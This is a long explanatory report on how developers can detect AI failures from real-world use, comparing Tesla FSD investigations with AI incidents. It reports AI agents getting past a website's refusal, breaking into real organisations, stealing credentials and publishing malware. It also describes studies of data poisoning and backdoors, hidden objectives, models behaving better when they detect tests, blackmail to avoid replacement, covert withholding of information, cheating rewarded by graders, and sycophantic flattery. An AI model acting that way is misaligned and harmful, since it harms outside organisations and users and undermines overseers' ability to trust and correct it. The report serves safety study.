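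The near misses made the pattern much clearer. Companies had filed only two crash reports about FSD driving into opposing lanes or trying to enter a road the wrong way, but owners had filed 18 complaints about the same behaviour, and NHTSA found two media reports. For red lights there were six crash reports, 18 complaints and one media report. Some complaints describe several errors, so the categories overlap. Near misses can also show where a fault recurs, as the cluster of incidents at the junction in Joppa did. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem at that junction, but does not say whether Tesla corrected the underlying behaviour elsewhere.

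Near misses are also hard to count, because the count depends on people choosing to complain. By 3 December, eight weeks after the case opened, NHTSA had 62 complaints, up from 44. Publicity may explain part of the rise, as it did with phantom braking. People can complain only about what they notice. A driver can see the car ignore a red light, but can't easily tell that its cameras have been blinded. None of the nine crashes in NHTSA's file on the visibility case came from an owner's complaint.

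The ratio of near misses to crashes also varies with the fault and with who reports it. Phantom braking produced thousands of reports and no known crashes, while about a quarter of the first incidents in the traffic-violation case were crashes. A count of near misses can reveal a fault early and, if reporting stays steady, show whether it is becoming rarer, but it does not show how many people the fault will injure.

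In its December letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the missing exposure figures. It requested monthly totals for the cars that had FSD and for the miles they drove with it engaged, suspended or off, plus any miles in an "unknown" category. It also asked Tesla to separate customers who had bought FSD from subscribers and people on free trials, who may have less practice in supervising it. The number of red lights that FSD approached would be a better measure of exposure to this fault than miles, since a car on a motorway meets few traffic lights.

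Tesla needed time to find the near misses in its own files. Asianet Newsable's *Tesla buys time on FSD probe* (2026) reports that searches for words connected with traffic violations returned many unrelated records, so staff had to read them individually. When Tesla asked for more time in January 2026, it had 8,313 records left and could process about 300 a day (NHTSA, 2026). It expected to complete detailed analysis of ten relevant incidents a week. On 4 March, NHTSA granted another extension, to 13 April, for information about Tesla's tests and software changes (NHTSA, 2026).

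### How many miles without a failure are enough

A developer with no recorded failures still has to ask how much that proves. Suppose every mile carries the same small probability *p* of a fatal crash, independently of every other mile. The probability of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

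(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −2.996

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 2.996/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, *n* trials without a failure would occur less than one time in twenty. The approximation works well even when *n* is small. After 100 trials without a failure, the exact limit is 2.95% and the rule gives 3%. The true rate may be much lower than the limit, but a clean record alone cannot show that.

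*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, estimates how far self-driving cars must drive to show that they are no worse than human drivers. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If self-driving cars drive *n* miles without a death, the 95% upper confidence bound on their death rate is about 3/*n*. A company would therefore need about 275 million miles without a death to bring that bound down to the human rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

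That test is also hard for a good car to pass. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would have a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. A car twice as safe would have a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe a 74% chance. If a death does occur, the company needs more miles to support the same claim:

| Deaths recorded | 95% upper limit on the rate | Miles needed to show a rate no worse than human drivers |
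|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/*n* | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74/*n* | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30/*n* | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75/*n* | 711 million |

The limits in the last three rows come from the same reasoning, using the probability of that many deaths or fewer. Measuring a death rate precisely takes far more miles than ruling out a bad one. At 95% confidence, the uncertainty in a count of *k* rare events is about 1.96/√*k* of the count, so an estimate accurate to within 20% needs about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, which is Kalra and Paddock's figure.

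It takes much less driving to measure the rate of more common events. Using the same 2013 statistics, Kalra and Paddock found that 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash, would be enough to show that a car was no worse than human drivers on that measure. This is the statistical reason for counting near misses and minor crashes. However, a system could have fewer minor crashes than people do and still have more fatal ones.

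The calculation assumes that the miles are typical of the roads where people will use the system and that the failure rate stays constant. A major software update partway through the count can change that rate. Failures also cluster. If the software fails at the same junction every time, people who drive through it each morning face a high risk even when the average failure rate is low.

### One failure in a million conversations

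Chatbots build up exposure much faster than cars. If a fault occurs in one conversation in a million, three million conversations have a 95% chance of including at least one case. A service that handled 100 million conversations a day would reach that number in about 43 minutes. If a developer could recognise every case and found none in three million conversations, it could say with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than one in a million.

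Counting failures depends on recognising them, and AI failures differ greatly in how visible they are to users. If people recognise only a share *d* of the failures, *n* conversations with no recognised failure limit the true rate to 3/(*d* × *n*). To support a limit of one in a million, the developer needs 30 million conversations if one failure in ten is recognised, and 3 billion if one in a thousand is. No number of conversations will reveal a fault that nobody can recognise. The developer also has to know *d*, which it can estimate only with an independent way of finding the failures it missed.

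Automatic monitoring helps, but it creates a problem like the one Tesla had with its keyword searches. Suppose 100 of a day's 100 million conversations contain real failures, and a monitor catches all of them but wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. It would flag about 100,000 harmless conversations that day, and staff working at Tesla's rate of 300 records a day would need almost a year to check all the alerts. A stricter monitor would produce fewer false alarms but would probably miss more real failures.

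The developer could instead have experts carefully read a random sample of conversations. Their results would be easier to trust, because the sample would not depend on what users complained about or what the monitor could detect. But *n* would then be only the number of conversations they read. If they read 3,000 and found no failures, they could say with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below one in a thousand. That limit is a thousand times too high to rule out a fault that occurs once in a million conversations.

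## Which AI failures show up in use and which stay hidden

Experts who read a random sample of conversations will find a failure only if the sample contains it and they recognise it. Many AI failures escape them. Some need a trigger that almost nobody types, and others please the person they are harming. Four questions help to sort these failures:

1. Does ordinary use trigger the failure?
2. Can the user recognise it?
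3. Does evidence of it return to the developer?
4. Does the system behave differently when someone is watching?

Car investigators rarely have to ask the fourth question, but Volkswagen's diesel cars gave them a reason to. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency found that software in the cars detected emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit.

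### A failure that users noticed

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints, some about the model supporting delusions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

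OpenAI found and reversed the fault within a week, much faster than in any of the Tesla cases. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days exposed many people. There had also been warnings before the release.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran the model on stored test questions, had experienced staff talk to it, tested for dangerous uses and gave it to a small group of users to compare with the old version. The stored tests mostly looked good and the small group seemed to like the update, but some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI released the update on the strength of the favourable numbers despite the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

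The numbers were favourable partly because they measured approval. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company then judged the update partly by asking users whether they liked it, so flattering answers could earn approval in both training and the trial. Adding more users to the trial would not have helped, because flattery that users liked would still have counted in the update's favour.

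The public probably noticed the flattery because it appeared suddenly. People could compare the model with the one they had used a week earlier, and they could show strangers what it had told them. If OpenAI had introduced the same flattery in small steps over a year, users could not have made that comparison. The people most affected may also have been the least likely to complain, since someone whose bad plan the model has just praised has little reason to press thumbs-down.

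OpenAI has since said that it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when it cannot measure them well. It also looks for unreported failures. Where users' settings allow it, AI models search past conversations for points where the user's mood worsens, and judge whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change. Conversations with such a drop in mood were roughly twice as likely to contain breaches of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. This search is suited to failures that annoy or upset people, but it would probably miss much of the sycophancy of April 2025, which put many users in a better mood.

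### An intrusion that nobody noticed

During an evaluation in June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine. A website that publishes statistics for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, refused some of its requests. The agent got around the refusal and opened non-public files.

The harm was small. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patients' records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". The delay in finding the intrusion was more serious. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents that the government later gave to parliament:

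| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the website has a weakness | 88 |
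| 24 September | The government announces the intrusion | 97 |

Some reports date the intrusion to 18 June, which it still was in the United States.

The Australian government and OpenAI could both have noticed the intrusion sooner. The agent acted on a government server, but the government's systems did not detect it, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that an investigation would examine why (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). OpenAI had records of what its agent did, but it found the incident only when it reviewed old training and evaluation runs. It began that review after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, an attack described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the Medicare intrusion "might not have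 been discovered" if the company had not sent its email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

In a statement published in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had seen early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways before July. Those signs did not lead the company to the other examples in its own files. Finding them is expensive because the search covers billions of runs. In October OpenAI was using about 7,000 dedicated processors to review some 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that the review goes back to November 2025. By October OpenAI had informed over 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents.

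Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most of the 19 incidents OpenAI had disclosed by mid-October happened in May or June, and that the company found or disclosed them months later. In one, an automated grader marked some of the agent's answers correct and others incorrect without consistently flagging how the agent had got them. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher whom Forlini quotes, thinks something similar happened before the Hugging Face attack. In his account, a scoring program that misses cheating rewards it, so the model cheats more often. If he is right, training strengthens failures that go unnoticed during it.

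OpenAI has since begun monitoring its models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unintended internet contact. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said this allowed the company to alert New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, compared with 83 days for Medicare. That is much faster, but it is only one case, and the alarm is designed for a kind of failure OpenAI already knows about. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no intrusions into Australian government systems. How reassuring this is depends on how likely the review was to catch one.

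Australia's government has accepted a recommendation to make companies report such incidents by a deadline, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a news story reposted on HeadTopics. A deadline could shorten the 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email. It would not shorten the 54 days before that record, a gap that the Standing General Order also leaves.

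The agent in the Medicare case also used an unreleased internal model, without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the incident is weak evidence of how often released agents do this. But it shows that an unreleased model's failures can still affect the public if the developer tests it on the live internet.

### Harm that builds up slowly

A person who comes to depend on a chatbot may have hundreds of conversations with it, none of which would alarm an expert who read it alone, because the failure lies in the sequence. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that many of the most consequential AI failures similarly look like normal operation, accumulate over time, and weaken the people and institutions that would otherwise have corrected them. Their paper is a perspective piece and offers no measurements of its own.

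In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or in one of two voice styles, and for different kinds of conversation. The participants sent more than 300,000 messages over four weeks. By the end, those who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers did not assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more. To find out which came first, a developer would have to follow users for months and compare them with people who used the chatbot less for reasons unrelated to their mood.

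In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and that the same share had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning. With around 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people in each group. These figures show how many users seem to be in difficulty, but not how many ChatGPT helped, harmed or left as they were, because OpenAI sees what people type and usually doesn't learn what happens to them afterwards.

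A developer sometimes learns of a failure through a lawsuit. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI after reading his long exchanges with ChatGPT. They allege that the company's own moderation software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. If they are right about the flags, the company already had the data it needed, but nobody acted on the pattern across his messages.

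The same month, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows longer. Testers mostly write short exchanges, but the people most at risk may talk for hours. Kasneci and Kasneci therefore recommend that developers assess whole histories of use and decide in advance what should trigger human review. Assessing whole histories reduces privacy, since following a vulnerable person across months of private conversation is a form of surveillance.

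### Misuse whose results the developer never sees

When a scammer uses a chatbot to write a convincing love letter, he sees no failure, because the chatbot did what he asked. The person harmed is the one who receives the letter, and she may never learn that an AI wrote it, let alone which one.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* of August 2025 describes a Telegram bot that helped romance scammers and had more than 10,000 monthly users. The bot offered several AI models and advertised Anthropic's Claude as the one with high emotional intelligence. Many of the requests would have looked innocent on their own, because honest people also ask for help writing a warm message in a foreign language. Anthropic could see requests to Claude but not the payments, which were made elsewhere. Police and banks hear from victims but usually cannot tell which model was involved, so they have no reason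 to contact its developer.

Misuse of agents leaves more evidence than misuse of text generation, because the harmful acts pass through the developer's own service. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, and attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic could see the steps of the attacks and concluded that a small number had succeeded. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, loses this evidence too, because anyone can run the model on their own computer without sending usage data back.

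The number of accounts a developer bans for misuse is a poor measure of how much misuse occurs. It can rise because misuse has grown or because detection has improved, and it falls when misusers learn to look like ordinary users. Drivers, by contrast, generally don't adapt to avoid detection. A Tesla owner has little reason to hide a crash into a parked car from the company.

### Behaviour that ordinary use rarely triggers

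In 2024 researchers at Anthropic showed that a model could keep a deliberately planted "backdoor", a behaviour that appears only after a particular cue, through standard safety training. Souly and colleagues (2025) tested how hard it would be for an outsider to plant one in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters on text that included a small number of poisoned documents, meant to make the models produce gibberish whenever they met a certain phrase. A hundred poisoned documents did not work reliably, but 250 did for every size of model, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

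The study does not show that an attacker could plant something dangerous in a leading product, because gibberish does little harm and the models were much smaller than frontier AI. But it shows why ordinary use would be a poor way to detect a backdoor. The 3/*n* rule does not help, because a model with a backdoor fails nearly every time the phrase appears and never otherwise. Three million normal conversations without a failure mean only that people seldom type the phrase, and an attacker who knows it can choose when to use it.

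An undesirable aim can also affect a model's behavior everywhere, but too mildly to attract attention. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known errors in the software that scored its answers. For example, the scorer favored chocolate in recipes, so the model learned to add chocolate where it did not belong. A cook might find this odd and think no more of it. Four teams then investigated the model without being told how it had been trained. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could only talk to the model as a customer can, did not.

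One game with four teams is too little evidence to establish a detection rate, but it suggests that a developer should not count on the public to uncover a hidden aim, even with very many users. A team that was looking for one could not find it through conversation alone.

### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect emissions tests, and language models seem to have picked up a similar ability without anyone intending it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. Given one test and one real exchange at random, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison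 group. Models and people both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats.

Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) put models in a simulated company where they could use blackmail to avoid being replaced. In one experiment, they asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was in a test. This is a correlation, so something else in a given run could have influenced both the conclusion and the blackmail. As Kasneci and Kasneci note, such simulations also do not establish how often models behave this way in deployment.

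*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, measured "covert actions", such as deliberately withholding relevant information from the user, in more than 180 staged environments. Training the model o3 to reason about a set of honesty principles before acting reduced its rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. The trained model also remarked more often in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. By altering those remarks, the researchers found that awareness of being tested reduced covert actions. Part of the thirtyfold improvement may therefore come from the model behaving better only when it thinks it is being tested, but the researchers could not determine how large that part is.

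By 2026, models' awareness of being tested was interfering with the tests. Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 for Anthropic, which published the outcome in the model's February system card. Apollo saw no clearly egregious behavior, but the model talked about being evaluated so often that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

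Real use can expose failures that a model hides during tests, which is one of the better arguments for learning from deployment. Researchers at West Virginia University helped to expose Volkswagen by measuring emissions on ordinary roads, where the cars' software had no test to detect. Real use of an AI model likewise lacks the artificial details that give a staged scenario away, and some developers now replay real conversations before release for that reason. However, someone still has to recognise the failure when it happens. The Volkswagen researchers could measure the exhaust with a sensor, but no equally direct instrument can detect whether a model has left something out on purpose. A model could also behave well in real use because it expects monitoring there. Real use also wouldn't settle Carlsmith's worry about a system that waits until it can succeed.

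### Checking that fades as systems improve

The failures described so far begin in the model, but deployment also creates one, because people check a system less as they come to trust it. Kasneci and Kasneci call the result "calibration debt", a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much its record justifies. The system is right most days, which gives people a reason to check less, and serious errors are too rare to correct the habit.

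A user who becomes less vigilant can cancel an improvement in an agent's reliability. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action once in 100 and its user catches nine out of ten, so one action in 1,000 does harm. The developer then releases a version that errs only once in 500. If the user has relaxed and now catches four errors out of ten, 1.2 actions in 1,000 do harm, slightly more than before, even though the agent errs a fifth as often.

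There is good evidence that drivers pay less attention as they get used to automation. In *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* (2021), Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 20 drivers for a month. Ten drove a Volvo that could steer and control its speed at the same time. By the end, these ten were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone, as they had been at the start. Once they were used to the system, they were also 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel when using it as when driving manually. The sample was small, and the study recorded inattention rather than crashes, though NHTSA's Autopilot investigation later linked the two.

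The closest equivalent for AI agents is the approval request, in which the agent asks the user's permission before editing a file or running a command. Anthropic found in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) that new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic reported in another 2026 post, on Claude Code's "auto mode", that users approve 93% of requests.

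These numbers suggest that people approve actions unread, but they don't prove it. If 93% of the requests are sensible, a careful reader would approve 93% of them. Experienced users in Anthropic's data also interrupted the agent more often than new users, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Some seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the agent's overall work and stepping in when needed, which may be a better way to supervise. Experienced users may also differ from new users in other ways, since people who distrusted the agent had probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

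A developer could test directly whether users catch harmful requests by adding a few that look harmful but are safe to run, and counting how many of them the user refuses. Airports test security staff in a similar way by projecting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. Repeating the test as users gain experience would show how much protection approval gives and when it begins to fail. Drivers and programmers also differ in how long they have to notice an error. A driver may have a second or two, while a programmer can take as long as she likes over a request. But an agent can produce requests faster than she can read them, and many companies bought the agent to save her time.

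People may also lose the skill they need to check an AI's work. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun using image-recognition AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, and changes in the patients or in workload could explain some of the fall. If the AI caused it, the doctors had become less able to catch growths the AI might miss.

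The developer's evidence also gets worse as users pay less attention. Users who check less also report less, so a fall in reports is even harder to interpret than it was for phantom braking, which every driver felt. If nobody reads a long document closely, a wrong figure in it may never be reported. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest that organisations make users explain important decisions in their own words, which would slow people down and leave a record of whether they had checked.

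The answers to the four questions differ by type of failure, and several of them are still guesses:

| Type and example | Does ordinary use trigger it? | Can the user recognise it? | Does evidence return to the developer? | Does behaviour change under observation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and visible: GPT-4o's flattery | Yes, constantly | Often, though some users liked it | Yes, within days | No sign of it |
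| Present but unnoticed: the Medicare intrusion | Occasionally, when agents can reach the internet | No, and the website's operator missed it too | Only when the developer searches its own records | Not known |
| Slow and spread out: emotional dependence | Yes, over weeks or months | Seldom; relatives may notice first | In fragments, usually without the outcome | No sign of it |
| Off the platform: romance scams | No, only deliberate misuse | The scammer sees no fault, and the victim cannot identify the model | Requests do, results rarely | The model's does not, but offenders adapt |
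| Rarely triggered: planted backdoors | Almost never | Only after the trigger appears | Almost none | It depends on the trigger |
| Sensitive to tests: covert actions | Not known | Rarely | Only if the developer monitors real use closely | Yes, in experiments |
| Created by use: fading checks | Yes, and more so with experience | Less and less | Reports fall as checking falls | People may check more carefully when watched |

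## Failures whose worst case is limited

Some failures stay hidden no matter how hard a developer looks for them, so anyone who plans to learn from deployment needs a severity bound, which is a justified upper limit on the harm that failures can do, alone or in combination, before anyone can react. The limit has to be justified by features of the system or its surroundings, such as how fast a car can go or which computers an agent can reach, and not just by a record of small harms so far.

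Suppose a shop lets an AI agent give refunds of up to $50. The cap limits each mistake, but if a bad update makes the agent refund $50 on each of the shop's 10,000 daily orders, the shop loses $500,000 a day. An alarm that stops the agent after an hour keeps the loss to about $21,000, while an accountant who checks the books weekly would find $3.5 million gone. Some customers may return the money, but nobody could undo the harm if the agent had sent customers' addresses to strangers.

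The example contains the four parts of a severity bound: limited harm per event, events that do not all happen at once, time to react, and reversibility. The first three combine roughly as

worst total harm ≈ *h* × *r* × *t*

where *h* is the most harm one event can do, *r* is the most events a single cause can set off per day, and *t* is the number of days before someone stops them. Reversibility determines how much of the total remains afterwards.

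The formula assumes that *r* stays steady, which is wrong for anything that spreads by itself, such as a computer worm or an infection. If cases double every three days, there are 32 times as many after 15 days and about 1,000 times as many after 30, so taking 30 days to react instead of 15 makes the outbreak 32 times larger.

### When one event outweighs all the others

Suppose two AI services each cause 1,000 small accidents a year, at $10,000 each, for a total of $10 million. One of them also has a 1% chance each year of a disaster costing $10 billion. On average the disaster adds $100 million a year, about 91% of that service's expected harm. But the service has about a 90% chance of going ten years without the disaster, and its record would then look the same as the safer service's.

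Ten years without a disaster show, with 95% confidence, only that the yearly chance of one is below about 26%. If each disaster would cost $10 billion, the average loss could still be as high as $2.6 billion a year, 260 times the observed loss. Showing that the yearly chance is below 1% would take about 300 years without a disaster. If engineers could instead show that no disaster would cost more than $50 million, and that at most one could happen each year, the same ten years would limit the average loss from disasters to about $13 million a year.

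### One crash and one bad update

Most car crashes harm only the people nearby. In 2021, 39,508 fatal crashes on American roads killed 42,939 people, or about 1.09 per fatal crash. A car that hits a bus or a fuel tanker could kill dozens, but the car's weight and speed and the number of people within reach limit the death toll.

The faults that NHTSA has investigated also tend to cause crashes one car at a time, because they depend on local conditions such as glare or a fire engine stopped in the lane. The nine crashes in the FSD visibility case were spread out enough for investigators to examine each one, but owners kept driving cars with the suspected fault in the meantime.

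A faulty update sent to millions of cars on the same night is a harder case. About 3.2 million cars have FSD. If each drives 30 miles a day, with FSD on for a third of those miles, they cover 32 million FSD miles a day. At the human death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about one person would die every three days over that mileage. If an update made fatal crashes a hundred times more common, about 35 people would die each day. If Tesla took three days to link the crashes to the update and switch FSD off, about 105 people would have died, roughly as many as die on all American roads in a day.

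That estimate assumes that the crashes are spread over the day. A shared trigger, such as an error in handling a date or a malicious command sent to every car, could make them happen at once. If 100,000 cars were moving with FSD on and all swerved together, and one in 100 killed somebody, 1,000 people would die within seconds, before Tesla could react. The number of cars on the road would still limit the toll, but few people would tolerate a limit that high.

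On 23 October 2021 Tesla sent an FSD update to a limited group of owners, and within hours some reported false collision warnings and sudden braking. Tesla halted the release, disabled the affected features or restored older software, and sent a corrected version within about two days. Its recall covered 11,704 cars, and the company knew of no crashes. The fault was obvious and the group was small, so the case is weak evidence of what would happen if a subtler fault went to everyone.

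An update can also break the system needed to correct it. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could no longer start properly, so staff had to repair them by hand. A carmaker that relies on over-the-air fixes needs its cars to still be able to receive them after a faulty update.

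The worst case for cars is therefore well limited when a fault is local, but only careful engineering can limit it when the whole fleet shares the fault. Brakes that work independently of the driving software help, as does a driver ready to use them. Tesla plans to remove the human supervisor, which would take away the second protection even though the cars would still share their software.

### People who never agreed to the trial

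A limit on the total harm does not determine who suffers it. Owners who switch on FSD have agreed to supervise it, but the people around the car have not agreed to its use. In 2019 a Tesla with Autopilot on ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked car.

One argument for allowing such trials is that bystanders already share the road with learner drivers, and would benefit if the software made crashes rarer. But legislatures set the rules for learners, and voters can change them. American law let Tesla put FSD on public roads without a comparable decision, though van de Poel's condition of approval by a democratic body would require one.

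Bystanders could also be worse off even if total deaths fell. For example, if a system cut deaths among car occupants from 20 to 10 but raised pedestrian deaths from 5 to 8, the total would fall from 25 to 18. A company that uses public roads to learn should therefore report harm to bystanders separately. Courts and insurers can compensate victims afterwards, but this does not replace asking for their consent beforehand.

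### Three breaches that began in tests

AI developers have also harmed people who were not part of their trials. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for signs that its model Claude had reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations in six runs.

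The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

| Model | What it did | What limited the harm |
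|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | No outside barrier reported; in all four runs the model recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5, in one run | Published malicious software on PyPI, a public registry of Python code; 15 real systems ran it, and the model used a security company's stolen credentials to go further | PyPI's security systems removed the software after about an hour |
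| An internal research model, in one run | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application | The model concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The harm seems to have been modest, but Anthropic had not set a limit in advance. The removal of the software from PyPI is the best evidence of an effective barrier, because it did not depend on Claude's behaviour. The research model's decision to stop is encouraging, but it came after the break-in. It is also a weaker protection, since the older Opus 4.7 had kept going in similar circumstances. Anthropic warns that three incidents are not a controlled comparison of its models.

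The failures were also linked, because the same mistake about internet access led to all three incidents. Anthropic did not find the incidents until 24 July, although the earliest dated from April, and the two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. An organisation can change stolen passwords but cannot be sure of recovering copied data.

Claude had not targeted the security company, whose scanner installed the malicious software during a routine check of new packages. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. It had left them off to measure what the models could do. Developers often test without safeguards for this reason, so the test environment itself needs to limit how severe a failure can be.

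The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar problem the same month. It tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off, according to its *Incident Report*. Its technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, reports 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 runs of two tests. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created an account on the code-sharing site GitHub and approached the maintainer of an open-source project as part of a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no resulting harm.

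### Thresholds for dangerous abilities

To justify a limit on the worst case, a developer can show either that a model is unable to do great harm or that something would stop it. In 2024, AISI published a template for the first kind of argument, which it calls an "inability" argument. AI companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which their own rules require stronger safeguards. When a model crosses one, the developer can no longer rely on inability and has to rely on the safeguards.

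OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking is Critical. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached it. OpenAI had released its first model at the level below, High, only in February.

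OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in one test, Astra spent 29 hours finding unknown flaws in a widely used browser and combining them into an attack that could run commands outside the browser's protective sandbox. The version tested lacked some of the browser's normal protections, but Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. In tests by Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with every protection in place.

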